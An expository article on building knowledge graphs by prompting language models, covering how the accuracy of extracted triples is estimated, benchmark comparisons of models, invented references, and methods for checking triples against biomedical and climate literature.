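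A model that answers from its weights has no passage to quote, so the evidence field in an extracted graph has to stay empty until someone finds a supporting source. The number of runs in which the model gave the statement should go in a separate field, because repeated answers from one model don't count as separate studies.

The model can suggest values for the other fields, but they may be less reliable than the triple. *Evaluating Large Language Models for IUCN Red List Species Information* (2025) tested models on species in the international list of threatened animals, plants and fungi. The models classified 94.9% of species correctly but gave the right conservation status for only 27.2%. Conservation status depends on numerical thresholds, such as how far a population has declined, and doses and durations are also numerical.

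Groza and colleagues suggest giving unconfirmed statements a "second-class" status, so that users can decide whether to rely on them. Orphanet already does something similar for genes that researchers suspect of causing a disease but have not confirmed. In a graph extracted from a model, every statement would start with that status, even statements about familiar drugs such as aspirin.

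## How many extracted statements are true and how the others go wrong

Nobody can check 100 million triples by hand, so the makers of large graphs estimate accuracy from random samples. Later evaluations followed the method Hu and colleagues used for the first GPTKB graph. For each of 1,000 triples, their program searched the web for the subject and object together and kept snippets from the top five pages. Llama 3.1 70B, serving as the entailment judge, then had to decide whether the snippets supported the triple, without using its own knowledge.

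The judge gives each triple one of four labels. The examples here come from a later hand check of GPTKB 2.0:

- True: the sources directly support the triple, as with (Calusa Beach, locatedIn, Monroe County, Florida).
- Plausible: the triple is consistent with the sources, but none of them states it.
- Implausible: the triple does not fit the sources. One example is (Victoria Street railway station, distanceFrom, Maitland railway station), which gives no distance.
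- False: the sources contradict the triple, as with (The Theory of Wages, mainSubject, unemployment).

The published results seem to show rapid progress:

| Graph and model | Judge | Triples | True | Plausible | Implausible | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTKB, GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 70B | 1,000 | 31% | 61% | 1% | 7% |
| GPTKB v1.5, GPT-4.1 | Llama 3.1 70B | 1,000 | 75.5% | 5.0% | not used | 19.5% |
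| GPTKB 2.0, GPT-5.1 | people | 200 | 94.5% | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| GPTKB 2.0, GPT-5.1 | a model that runs its own web searches | 1,000 | 92.8% | 5.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% |

For v1.5, Hu and colleagues also checked 100 triples by hand. They found 75% correct and 14% incorrect, and could not judge the rest, mostly because parts of those triples made no sense.

### What "plausible" hides

Which of the first two graphs is more accurate depends on how one counts the plausible triples. If they count as correct, GPT-4o-mini's graph is 92% accurate and GPT-4.1's is 80.5% accurate. If they are excluded, both graphs are about 79% accurate. GPT-4.1's graph is more than twice as accurate only if every plausible triple counts as an error.

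A judge usually calls a triple plausible when five snippets neither confirm nor refute it. The triple may be a real fact that few web pages mention, or an invention that nobody has had a reason to contradict. For example, GPT-4o-mini output a made-up spouse for the cartoonist Jorge Cham, and a judge can only call that triple plausible unless a snippet covers his family. The team later estimated that more than 60% of this graph was invented, which would require most of its plausible triples to be false.

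The encyclopedia that GPT-5-mini wrote from memory has the same problem. *LLMPEDIA* compares claims from the encyclopedia's articles with the full Wikipedia article on the same subject. Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims, contradicted 1.2%, and did not settle the other 30.5%. GPT-5-mini was right about two thirds of the time if the unsettled claims are counted, and 97% of the time if they are not.

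### Why the three graphs do not show a trend

Almost everything changed between the first graph and GPTKB 2.0, including the model, the judge, the evidence and how duplicates were merged. For GPTKB 2.0, the model was also prompted to give fewer facts about popular subjects.

The judge alone makes a large difference. Hu and colleagues had three models judge triples from GPTKB 2.0 without the descriptions of their subjects:

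| Judge | True | Plausible | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, with fixed search queries | 79.9% | 0% | 19.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, with its own searches | 76.2% | 19.2% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its own searches | 83.9% | 11.7% | 1.4% |

The judges roughly agreed on how many triples were true. But Llama 4 Scout labelled a fifth of the triples false, while the other two judges labelled almost none false and many more plausible. Scout's results look similar to those for v1.5, which also came from a Llama model with fixed queries. GPTKB 2.0 would therefore probably have scored around 80% on the older test, about five points above v1.5 instead of nineteen.

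The other large factor is whether the judge sees the one-sentence description that GPTKB 2.0 stores with each entity. Hu and colleagues report that the true rate fell from 92.8% to 80.0% without it. (The 80.0% equals the average of the three judges above.) The description helps because many names are ambiguous, and without it a judge may search for the wrong John Martin. It could also bias the judge, since GPT-5.1 wrote both the description and the triple.

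People also rated fewer triples as true when they couldn't see the descriptions. In a trial before the main crawl, they rated 83.5% of 200 GPT-5.1 triples as true without descriptions, compared with 94.5% in the final check. The samples differ, but this suggests that ambiguity accounts for much of the difference. Anyone who copies triples out of such a graph should copy the descriptions with them.

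Even the share of statements that people rate as true depends on who is judging. Two of the graph's makers did the checking, and they disagreed about ten of the 100 triples they both labelled. The second checker rated 90% as true.

There is better evidence that stronger models state more verifiable facts. Hu and colleagues ran the original snippet test on crawls of about 20,000 entities each from three models. It confirmed 38% of the triples from GPT-4o-mini, 69% from Llama 3.1 70B and 78% from GPT-4o. The Llama figure needs some caution because Llama also judged the triples, but the 40-point gap between the two OpenAI models is too large to dismiss.

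### Accuracy by subject

Ghosh and colleagues broke down the results for GPT-4.1's graph by subject:

| Subject | False | Plausible | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 27.3% | 0% | 72.7% |
| Sports | 24.1% | 8.4% | 67.5% |
| Science | 23.8% | 5.6% | 70.6% |
| Business | 23.0% | 8.1% | 68.9% |
| Organisations | 20.0% | 7.8% | 72.2% |
| Persons | 19.3% | 6.5% | 74.2% |
| Locations | 17.5% | 6.8% | 75.7% |

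Nearly a quarter of the scientific triples were false, which is too many for scientists to use the graph without checking it. But science is not clearly worse than other subjects. The share of true triples varies by only eight percentage points across the seven subjects, and a sample of this size can produce that much variation by chance. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that business and sports score lowest because their facts soon go out of date and are often numerical, though many scientific facts are numerical too.

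They also suggest that politics has no plausible triples because the model mirrors a polarised debate. A small sample is a simpler explanation, since 8 true and 3 false triples would give exactly these percentages.

Web snippets are also weak evidence for specialised science, because they may repeat a popular simplification or omit the conditions under which a result holds. A scientific graph therefore needs checking against research papers.

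### Three kinds of error

Ghosh and colleagues checked random triples from GPT-4.1's graph by hand until they had 50 that they could not confirm. In 32 of them (64%), the subject was real but the object was wrong. Nine (18%) had a doubtful subject, and another nine had a garbled relation.

Wrong objects are the hardest errors to notice because they are usually closely related to the right answer. The graph lists William McKinley as the current representative of Ohio's 7th congressional district. McKinley, who died in 1901, represented a different Ohio district in Congress. A pharmacological equivalent would be (aspirin, inhibits, thromboxane synthase). Thromboxane synthase is a real enzyme that acts one step after the enzyme aspirin blocks. Checking that aspirin and thromboxane synthase both exist would not reveal the mistake, and a web search would find many pages that mention them together,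 so a scientist has to find a source for the relation itself.

Every triple about a doubtful subject is itself doubtful, so an expert can save time by first checking whether the subject exists. But doubtful subjects include ambiguous and obscure ones as well as invented ones. Ghosh and colleagues describe one example, "John Stewart (British Army officer, died 1811)", as both obscure and ambiguous. Deleting every subject that a quick search fails to find would therefore remove some real ones, which in science could include rare diseases or little-studied proteins.

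Garbled relations probably come from merging, and they can be fixed by restoring the original wording from the extraction record and then checking other triples with the same relation. These errors make the model seem less accurate than it is. If the 50 triples are typical, garbled relations account for four or five of the 25 percentage points by which the graph falls short of fully true, though this estimate is rough because it is based on only nine cases.

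Errors can also come in groups. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski report that GPT-5.4 named Bruce Goff as the architect of the Donald L. Conner House and placed the house in Norman, in Cleveland County, Oklahoma. These details fit together, since Goff taught architecture in Norman, but the reference sources contradict all of them. An expert who finds one wrong triple about a subject should check the others, even if they agree with each other.

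### Does accuracy fall further from the seed?

In the first graph, the share of triples confirmed by the snippet test fell as the crawl went deeper. It was 38% in the first five layers but 31% in the graph as a whole. The share of entities that a web search could confirm also fell, to about 70% in the tenth layer.

Ghosh and colleagues tested 100 triples from each layer of GPT-4.1's graph and found no significant decline in accuracy from layer to layer, although the entities became less likely to be in Wikidata. They conclude that the model's knowledge extends well into the long tail. They may be right, but a sample of 100 has a margin of error of eight or nine points, which could hide a gradual decline.

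The true rate can also fall because evidence is scarce. In *LLMPEDIA*, Wikipedia supported 94% of the claims in GPT-5-mini's articles one link from the seed, but only 56% of those six links away. The share that Wikipedia neither supported nor contradicted rose from 4% to 43%, while the share it contradicted never exceeded 2%. The decline in the first GPTKB graph may have a similar cause, since most of its unconfirmed triples were plausible rather than false, though some of its entities were plainly invented.

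Distance from the seed is a poor guide to which triples an expert should check first, because a triple far from the seed may be harder to verify but no more likely to be wrong.

### Why the same model scores 90% in an examination

GPT-4.1 answers 90.2% of questions correctly on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, but only about 75% of the triples in the graph extracted from it are true. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because MMLU tests whether the model can choose the right answer from a list, while the triples are statements it generated.

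On MMLU, the model picks one of four answers, whereas in a crawl it has to produce the answer and often chooses the question as well. Guessing raises MMLU scores but explains little of the gap, because a model that knew 87% of the answers and guessed the others at random would score about 90%.

The choice of subjects probably matters more. People write exam questions about things they consider worth knowing and have an answer for. A crawl covers whatever comes up, and 57% of the entities in GPT-4.1's graph are not in Wikidata. Ghosh and colleagues see this as the availability bias of fixed tests. Garbled relations and true facts that the search could not confirm also lower the graph's score.

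*LLMPEDIA* finds a similar gap for GPT-5-mini, whose true rate is more than 21 points below its MMLU score, and attributes it mainly to unverifiable claims. Such claims seem to explain less of the gap for GPT-4.1, since counting its plausible triples as true raises its true rate to only 80.5%. But a Llama judge with fixed queries may label some unsupported triples false, and the hand check found 14% incorrect instead of 19.5%. The MMLU score still doesn't indicate how many of the statements a model generates are right.

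### Measuring what a model leaves out

A model that states only one safe fact about each subject can have a true rate of 100% and still produce an almost empty graph. Giordano and Razniewski therefore built a benchmark that also measures how much a model leaves out.

They took 10,000 random subjects from Wikipedia and collected the Wikipedia article and up to 20 web documents for each. Llama 4 Scout extracted about 110 reference triples per subject from this material. The models being tested received the prompt from the first GPTKB graph, and a small Google model, Gemma 4 26B, judged their answers in both directions:

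- Precision is the share of the model's triples that the collected documents support. For each triple, the judge sees the ten most relevant passages.
- Recall is the share of the reference triples that follow from the model's answer.
- F1 combines the two: F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Six of the 20 models show the range of results on 500 of these subjects:

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
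|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0% | 34.9% | 0.452 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.4% | 26.4% | 0.402 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 25.0% | 0.390 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 55.1% | 24.6% | 0.340 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 92.8% | 8.9% | 0.162 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 27.6% | 5.6% | 0.093 |

GPT-5 Nano had the highest precision of all 20 models, but it produced only about four triples per subject. Gemini 3 Flash produced 45 per subject and ranked first overall, even though a third of its triples lacked support. No model covered more than 35% of the reference triples. The reference collection is itself limited, because 20 documents contain only about 41% of the information in 200.

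In a test that the earlier snippet checks did not include, the judge accepted 91.5% of triples taken from Wikipedia, and only 2.2% after Giordano and Razniewski replaced their objects with ones from other triples. However, it accepted only 56.2% of the reference triples taken from web pages, partly because the search often missed the relevant passage. The models' true precision is therefore probably higher than the measured precision. Across all models, the documents contradicted only 11.5% of triples and left 24.2% undecided.

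Builders of scientific graphs can trade coverage for precision. When Giordano and Razniewski restricted GPT-5.4 to a fixed list of relations from Schema.org, a vocabulary for describing web content, its precision rose from 70.9% to 83.9%, but its recall fell by about half, to 11.7%. They ran this test without step-by-step reasoning, so its figures can't be compared with those in the table. Asking for fewer facts affected GPT-5.4 less than restricting its relations did. It had a larger effect on DeepSeek V3.2, whose precision ranged from 49.4% when the prompt suggested the largest numbers of facts to 68.6% when it suggested the smallest.

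In a separate test of ten kinds of subject, all three models got their second-best F1 score on scientific concepts, after events. The documents supported 84.3% of GPT-5.4's triples about scientific concepts and 59.8% of DeepSeek's. These concepts all had a substantial Wikipedia article, so the result is weak evidence about specialised research topics. People ranked last, partly because GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of the 100 people, possibly because of safety training.

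A subject's popularity affected recall more consistently than precision. GPT-5.4's recall was 39% for the subjects with the most Wikidata statements and 24% for those with the fewest, while its precision fell from 79% to 76%. DeepSeek's precision fell from 63% to 51%. With a strong model, the entry for a little-known enzyme may be shorter but not much less accurate, though even the least popular subjects tested were in Wikipedia.

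These results also depend on the set-up. In May 2026, Giordano and Razniewski published an earlier version with 200 subjects and Llama 4 Scout as the judge. Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, came second in that version and fourth in the later one. More reasoning made almost no difference in the earlier version, but in the later one it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.286 to 0.438 because its output contained more facts.

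A comparison of nine OpenAI models with the same judge shows progress over time most clearly. F1 rose from 0.135 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.443 for GPT-5.5, with sharp dips at GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. Precision stayed between about 75% and 88%, and most of the improvement came from recall. Newer models mainly yield more of their knowledge, so the rise in measured accuracy from 31% to 94.5% across the GPTKB graphs greatly overstates how much more accurate the models' statements have become.

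## How statements are checked against the scientific literature

A random sample can show how accurate a graph is overall, but a scientist who wants to rely on one triple needs to know whether published research supports that triple. The supporting source that someone finds afterwards belongs in a separate field from the extraction record, because the two answer different questions:

| | Extraction record | Supporting source |
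|---|---|---|
| Question | How did the triple get into the graph? | Does published research support it? |
| Contents | model and version, prompt, date, original wording, later merges | paper, quoted passage, verdict, name of the judge, date of the search |
| If it is missing | nobody can trace or repeat the extraction | the triple stays unconfirmed |

A paper found afterwards doesn't show where the model learned the fact. Many texts mention that aspirin blocks cyclooxygenase-1, and the model may have learned it from a textbook, a patient leaflet or an online forum. The paper can even be newer than the model, as when an article from 2026 supports a triple that GPT-4.1 produced in 2025. Models keep no record of which text each fact came from. Belova, Xiao and colleagues (2025) therefore warn in *GraphMERT*, a study of how to build medical graphs from research papers, that extracting knowledge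 from a model's weights obscures its origin.

### Why a model's own references are weak evidence

A model without a search tool can invent both a triple and the reference for it, because it generates both from the same weights. Asking such a model for references is therefore an unreliable way to check its triples.

Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, tested how reliably language models supply references. They removed one reference from each of 69 passages in biomedical papers and prompted the models to supply it without web search. Then they looked up every title in four bibliographic indexes. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% gave a title that matched no paper, and only 14.9% were correct in every detail. For the five models released in 2026, 35.3% of responses gave a title that matched no paper, and 31.8%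 were correct in every detail.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of invention, 10.2%, but it declined to give a reference 52.1% of the time. Of the references it did give, 21.3% were invented. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most accurate model, with 54.6% of its responses correct in every detail. The rates of invention may be higher than in ordinary use, because 50 of the 69 passages were published with an invented reference and may have no real paper that fits them.

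Even references to real papers often had wrong details. Among those with a real title and a working identifier, only 51.7% had the right authors. Typically the model named the right first author and made up the others. Another model gave the correct title of a study on fat tissue and heart disease but the PubMed number of a paper on orthodontics. A program that uses such a number to find the paper will attach the wrong one to the triple.

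Other tests show a similarly wide range. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a study in which 13 models invented between 14% and 95% of their references. Earlier work reviewed in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) suggests that models invent more references on unfamiliar topics, where scientists most need them.

Newer models don't always invent fewer references. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026), a study of research-level mathematics, compared four pairs of older and newer models without internet access. The share of references that were invented rose from 10.2% to 20.1% between two DeepSeek models but fell from 22.2% to 14.7% between two large Qwen models. In every pair, though, the newer model cited so much more that its answers contained more invented references on average. One suggested explanation is that models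 trained with search tools learn a habit of citing and keep it when they can't search.

A reference can also be real and still not support the claim. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, separates three questions: whether a source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the intended use. Topaz and colleagues tested only existence and bibliographic accuracy. SourceCheckup, which the article discusses, tested whether sources supported medical answers. Even when the model had retrieved documents and the links were valid, the sources did not always fully support the answer.

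*Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) points out that a model connected to a database can still corrupt bibliographic details while it processes the search results. Having a program copy the reference directly from the database is safer.

### One triple through the check

A sound check requires searching for evidence independently, without relying on any reference the model gives. *Identifying symptom etiologies using syntactic patterns and large language models* describes such a method. ChatGPT lists possible causes of a symptom, such as disc herniation for sciatica, and a program retrieves candidate sentences for each cause. A model then ranks the sentences by how explicitly they express the causal link and discards those that don't. A final prompt is used to check whether the best sentence is valid evidence.

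For (aspirin, inhibits, cyclooxygenase-1), a full check could run as follows:

1. Match the terms. A program finds aspirin and cyclooxygenase-1 in standard vocabularies and collects their other names, such as "acetylsalicylic acid", "COX-1" and the gene symbol PTGS1.
2. Search the literature. It looks for papers that mention both under any of these names. It also searches for phrases like "did not inhibit", because a search for support alone will tend to find only support.
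3. Select passages. It keeps the few sentences most likely to settle the question, with enough surrounding text to show what "this enzyme" refers to.
4. Judge each passage. An entailment judge decides whether the passage supports the triple, contradicts it or does neither.
5. Attach the citation. The program copies the reference from the database and stores it with the quoted passage, the verdict and the date.
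6. Flag the rest. Triples with an unmatched term, no relevant passage or conflicting passages go to an expert, each with the reason.

Judging is the hardest step. These invented passages show the distinctions a judge has to make:

| Passage | Verdict on the triple |
|---|---|
| "Aspirin irreversibly inhibited COX-1 in human platelets." | supports it |
| "Aspirin inhibits cyclooxygenase." (from a 1970s paper) | supports it only in part, because scientists did not yet know that the enzyme has two forms |
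| "We measured COX-1 in biopsies from patients taking aspirin." | does neither |
| "Ibuprofen taken beforehand prevented aspirin from inhibiting COX-1." | gives a condition that belongs in a qualifier |

The false triple (aspirin, inhibits, thromboxane synthase), which names the enzyme after the one aspirin inhibits, would pass the first three steps. Only a judge that reads the passages closely would catch the error. A judge that relies on its own knowledge might reach the right answer here, but it might also approve a familiar statement that the passage doesn't support. The check would then record the judge's belief as evidence from a paper.

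Checking one triple at a time also makes errors easier to locate, because the claims in a graph are already separate. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* notes that existing methods for long medical answers do not validate, trace and correct each claim individually.

### Disease associations checked against PubMed

In *From Knowledge Generation to Knowledge Verification*, Hamed, Crimi and colleagues (2025) ran the first two steps on a large scale. They had ChatGPT pair diseases with drugs, symptoms or genes and give an identifier for each term. A program looked up the names in four biomedical vocabularies and then searched PubMed abstracts for each pair. A pair counted as verified if at least one abstract contained both terms.

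| Pairs | Number | Names found in the vocabularies | Verified, 2009–2014 abstracts | Verified, 2020–2024 abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease and drug | 2,625 | diseases 98%, drugs 91% | 86% | 90% |
| Disease and gene | 5,008 | diseases 88–97%, genes 80% | 83% | 89% |
| Disease and symptom | 5,466 | diseases 99%, symptoms 61% | 49% | 62% |

The figures for symptoms are low partly because ChatGPT used different terms from the vocabulary. It wrote "itchy blisters" where the vocabulary has "blister", and "sad mood" where the vocabulary has "depression". The search needs more synonyms to catch these matches, and a statement that fails to match for this reason may still be true.

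The identifiers were worse than the names, and many were invalid. In one published example, ChatGPT gave hypertension the code DOID:9351, although its code in the Human Disease Ontology is DOID:10763. A program that used the codes instead of the names would have searched for the wrong things.

The high figures for drugs and genes are weak evidence that the pairs are medically correct. Hamed and colleagues say the drug pairs link diseases to drugs that treat or manage them. But their three examples pair breast cancer with the epilepsy drug carbamazepine, asthma with the HIV drug zidovudine, and high cholesterol with the antidepressant fluoxetine. None of these drugs is a standard treatment for the disease it is paired with. An abstract about a breast cancer patient who takes carbamazepine for seizures would still verify the first pair.

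Co-mention can't establish what the relation is, its direction or whether it exists. An abstract reporting that a drug failed counts as much as one reporting that it worked. Hamed and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine the meaning of the co-mentions, and they treat pairs without a co-mention as "yet to be verified" rather than wrong.

The rate also depends on how much literature is searched. For the same set of pairs, the average number of abstracts mentioning a drug pair rose from 31 in the earliest period to 107 in the latest, and the share of verified pairs rose too. With enough abstracts, almost any two common medical terms will appear together somewhere. The study doesn't test how many pairs would pass if the diseases and drugs were shuffled at random. If 70% of those pairs passed, a rate of 90% would mean little.

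Rare co-mentions can be just as hard to interpret. Hamed and colleagues examined the pairing of lapatinib with non-small cell lung cancer, which few abstracts mention, and concluded that it was correct. They also cited the drug's approval for breast cancer, a different disease, as evidence. Someone has to read the abstracts to find out whether lapatinib helps patients with lung cancer.

In another part of the study, four ChatGPT models each wrote about 5,000 fictitious abstracts, and the program searched these for the same pairs. It found at most 14% of the drug pairs and 29% of the symptom pairs in any one model's abstracts. This measures how consistent the models are with each other, so a pair could pass because two models make the same mistake.

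### Existing graphs as fact-checkers

Instead of searching papers, a program can compare a statement with a graph that experts have already compiled. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs*, tested this with a system called FAITH. It has GPT-4o split a medical answer into triples, matches their terms to UMLS, and finds the shortest path between subject and object among the 23 million links in UMLS. It then scores each triple by its path:

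score = S / [ Σ exp(100 × P(nᵢ)) / u(rᵢ) + 1 / u(rₘ) ]

Here *m* is the number of links in the path, and the sum runs over the nodes *n*₁ to *n*ₘ₋₁ between subject and object. S is the average similarity in meaning between the relations on the path and the relation in the triple. P measures how central a node is in the whole graph, and *u* measures how closely a relation on the path is associated with the one in the triple.

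Suppose for simplicity that *u* is always 1. A direct link then scores S, and a path through one obscure node, with P close to 0, scores about S/2. If the node is generic, like "disease", with P at 0.01, the score drops to S/3.7, because two things linked only through "disease" may have little to do with each other. The score for a whole answer is the average of its triples' scores.

Twenty British clinicians rated answers to 16 medical questions, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.70 with FAITH's scores. The correlation was only 0.08 for BLEU, a standard measure that compares an answer's wording with a reference answer. The clinicians also marked the most incorrect claim in each flawed answer. In 83.6% of cases, it was among the five claims that FAITH scored lowest. FAITH is therefore useful for deciding which claims an expert should check first, though five claims may be a large part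 of a short answer.

Gaps in the reference graph limit the check in two ways:

- If a term is missing, FAITH labels the triple "unverifiable" and leaves it out of the average. This protects true statements about new drugs, but an invented drug will usually be missing too, so the invention doesn't lower the answer's score.
- If a link is missing, the shortest path is longer or doesn't exist, and a true statement can look doubtful.

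When Zhou and colleagues randomly removed 20% of the nodes or inserted false links, FAITH's performance fell. With two other medical graphs, the models ranked in the same order, but performance varied with the graph.

Triples extracted from a model will often contain terms that no vocabulary lists. A curated graph is best at confirming established facts, which are also the easiest for experts to confirm. Checking new or obscure statements still requires searching the papers themselves.

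### Graphs built from papers

Some graphs come with the evidence attached because a program builds them directly from papers. One of the most thoroughly documented covers climate science. Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro read 2,000 papers and return triples, each with the passage that supports it. Three filters followed:

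| Stage | What it removes | Triples left | Correct, according to a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | | 39,964 | 94.1% |
| Schema check | relations that do not fit the kinds of things they link | 28,914 | 94.3% |
| Quotation check | passages that the program cannot find in the paper | 27,900 | 94.7% |
| Support check | triples that the passage does not support | 23,327 | 99.0% |

Only the support check noticeably improves accuracy. The schema check mostly removes true statements that the graph can't represent. For instance, it removes one paper's statement that the climate model MRI-CGCM3 produces a wind variable, because the schema allows only a component of a climate model, such as its atmosphere module, to produce a variable. The quotation check ensures that readers can find the evidence. Most of the passages it couldn't find came from tables and figures, which Gemini and the text-matching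 program had read differently.

Gemini 2.5 Flash both did the support check and produced the accuracy figures in the table, so the 99% could have reflected the model's consistency rather than the accuracy of the triples. To test this, three annotators with doctorates in related fields judged 1,000 of the original triples. They confirmed 625 of the 631 that passed all three filters, which is also 99%.

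Acharya and colleagues report how well Gemini agreed with the annotators as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Correcting for chance agreement matters because most of the triples were valid, so two judges who approved nearly everything would usually agree even if they hadn't read carefully. Gemini and the first annotator agreed on 95% of triples, but they would have agreed on about 86% by chance, so kappa is 0.64. Gemini's kappa with each of the three annotators ranged from 0.64 to 0.70, while the annotators' kappa with each other ranged from 0.62 to 0.69. Gemini therefore agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other.

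The support check's rejections were much less reliable than its approvals. In the annotated sample, most annotators judged 79% of the rejected triples to be valid. One rejected triple links the climate model FIO-ESM v2.0 to its land component, CLM4.0, but the quoted passage describes the upgrade to CLM4.0 without naming FIO-ESM v2.0. A graph for experts should keep rejected triples and flag them, since deleting them would mostly remove true statements.

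The filters are cheap compared with reading the papers, which cost about $400. The support check cost about $3. A graph extracted from a language model could use the same check, but unlike a graph built from papers, it would first need a search for passages.

The finished climate graph has 755,308 links, but most come from existing catalogues or record metadata such as authors and keywords. The papers contributed 6,530 distinct links between entities such as climate models, variables and instruments. Even among the last 500 papers, 73% of the assertions were new to the graph. If a true statement about climate models is missing from the graph, the most likely reason may be that it appears in a paper outside the collection.

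### Reading a text but answering from memory

A graph built from papers is an independent check only if its triples really come from the papers. Belova and colleagues found signs that they may not. They had Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, extract triples from abstracts about diabetes, and compared the result with that of GraphMERT, a much smaller model that they trained on the abstracts and a set of triples from UMLS. After removing malformed triples, they had Qwen3-32B judge both graphs under two rules:

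| Graph | The text must support the triple | The judge may also accept general truths |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 55.6% | 71.9% |
| GraphMERT | 76.9% | 80.2% |

The looser rule added 16 percentage points for Qwen3-32B but only 3 for GraphMERT. Belova and colleagues conclude that the large model "relies heavily on its background knowledge" when it builds a graph. Many of its triples apparently came from that knowledge rather than from the text. Some of its triples were also false, such as (diabetes, has_method, mammography), which links two terms that merely appeared in the same abstract.

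The size of this effect depends on the judge. Qwen3-32B was judging its own output, and it probably accepts its own statements as general truths. Belova and colleagues also had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge both graphs before the malformed triples were removed. Excluding cases where Gemini gave no verdict, the looser rule added between 5 and 6 points for each graph, so the difference in its effect between the graphs disappears.

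Models can also make the opposite mistake and rely too heavily on a text. Belova and colleagues wrote a passage that described chronic kidney disease as a renal disorder but focused on slight changes in patients' brains. They then asked four leading models to name the site of the disease. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly named the kidneys. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, named part of the brain and quoted the passage as evidence.

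Later models seem to follow the text more closely. *Are Large Language Models Effective Knowledge Graph Constructors?* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 17 papers about children's mental well-being. The models read three sentences at a time, and the graph recorded the source of each triple they extracted. Most models scored around 4 out of 5, with few invented statements. GPT-4.1 assigned the scores, and in a test on 249 triples its scores exactly matched those of human experts 81% of the time. The field and the scoring differ from those in the diabetes study, so the results don't show how much of the improvement comes from the models.

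Extraction from documents is therefore hard to separate from extraction from weights. If GPT-5.4 states a fact from memory, and a graph that GPT-5.4 built from papers contains the same fact, the agreement may show only that the model repeated itself. Quoting a passage for each triple reduces this risk because a reader can compare the two. The risk remains in automatic checks because the judge also has background knowledge. The climate project's instructions allow the judge to use domain knowledge to work out what a passage refers to.

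### What a search of the literature misses

A paper can clearly support a statement and still be wrong. In May 2020, *The Lancet* published a study that linked the drug hydroxychloroquine to more deaths among Covid patients. Three of its authors retracted it within two weeks because they could not vouch for the data. An entailment judge is given only the passage, so it would correctly find that the paper supports the link. The program has to look up retractions separately and repeat the search periodically, because a journal may retract a paper years after the first check.

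Papers that repeat a retracted finding usually carry no warning about the retraction. The climate graph stores every paper that asserts a link, and 11% of the links between entities have two or more papers. But the graph doesn't distinguish the paper that first reported a finding from papers that restate it, so several papers may all rest on one experiment.

A search that stops at the first supporting passage can miss that a finding is contested. For (aspirin, prevents, heart attack), it would soon find a supporting trial but miss the dispute over aspirin's use in healthy people. Counting papers for and against doesn't resolve such a dispute, because one large trial can outweigh many small ones. The graph should keep passages from both sides, along with the type of study and the patients involved.

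Publication bias is harder to detect because the contrary evidence is not in print. Suppose 20 teams test whether a drug lowers the level of a certain protein, and the drug has no effect. At the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, one team on average will find an effect by chance. If only that team publishes, a search returns one supporting paper and none against. Public registries can show that other teams ran clinical trials and never reported the results, but unpublished laboratory experiments rarely leave a public record.

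Many true statements have no supporting paper. Some are too obvious to specialists for anyone to publish, and others are recorded only in company files, laboratory notebooks or manuals. Sometimes a supporting paper exists, but the program misses it because it searched only abstracts and the relevant detail, such as a dose, is in the full text. "No source found" should therefore remain a separate label from "false".

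The literature is also becoming less independent of the models. Topaz and colleagues cite an estimate that 89% of biomedical papers from the end of 2025 show signs of writing help from a language model. This help may be limited to grammar, but it can also introduce false claims and references. An earlier audit by the same team found a paper on urinary surgery in which 18 of the 30 references were invented. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* cites an audit which found that the share of papers with invented references at three major language technology conferences rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025.

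A model's mistake could enter a paper and later appear to confirm the same mistake in a graph. This is most likely to happen in the background sentences of introductions, because they summarise other work and authors may not check them closely. Passages that report the paper's own measurements are safer sources, so the check should use them where possible.

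## How experts inspect and correct the graph

Automatic literature checks leave some triples that only an expert can settle. The expert has to find these triples, see them in context and change the wrong ones. The GPTKB websites are good for finding and viewing triples but not for changing them. The evidence on correction comes almost entirely from graphs built automatically from papers.

### Looking up, counting and comparing

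A pharmacologist who asks a chat model about aspirin gets a readable answer but can't tell what the model left out. In a graph, the entry for aspirin lists every stored statement about it, and clicking on cyclooxygenase-1 brings up everything stored about that enzyme. Users can also count entries. Hu and colleagues used one query to count 120,497 films and 118,993 companies in the graph extracted from GPT-4.1.

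Such queries use SPARQL, the standard query language for these graphs. A SPARQL query describes a pattern of triples and returns everything that fits. For example, an expert might look for contradictions by asking which drugs the graph describes as both inhibiting and activating the same enzyme:

```
SELECT ?drug ?enzyme
WHERE {
  ?drug :inhibits ?enzyme .
  ?drug :activates ?enzyme .
}
```

The words with question marks are placeholders, and each must stand for the same thing on both lines. A real query also needs an opening line with the graph's web address. The results are only possible errors, since a drug might inhibit an enzyme at one dose and activate it at another. The query also misses drugs whose triples use another relation, such as "blocks". This is a serious limitation in a graph like GPTKB 2.0, which has 207,633 relations.

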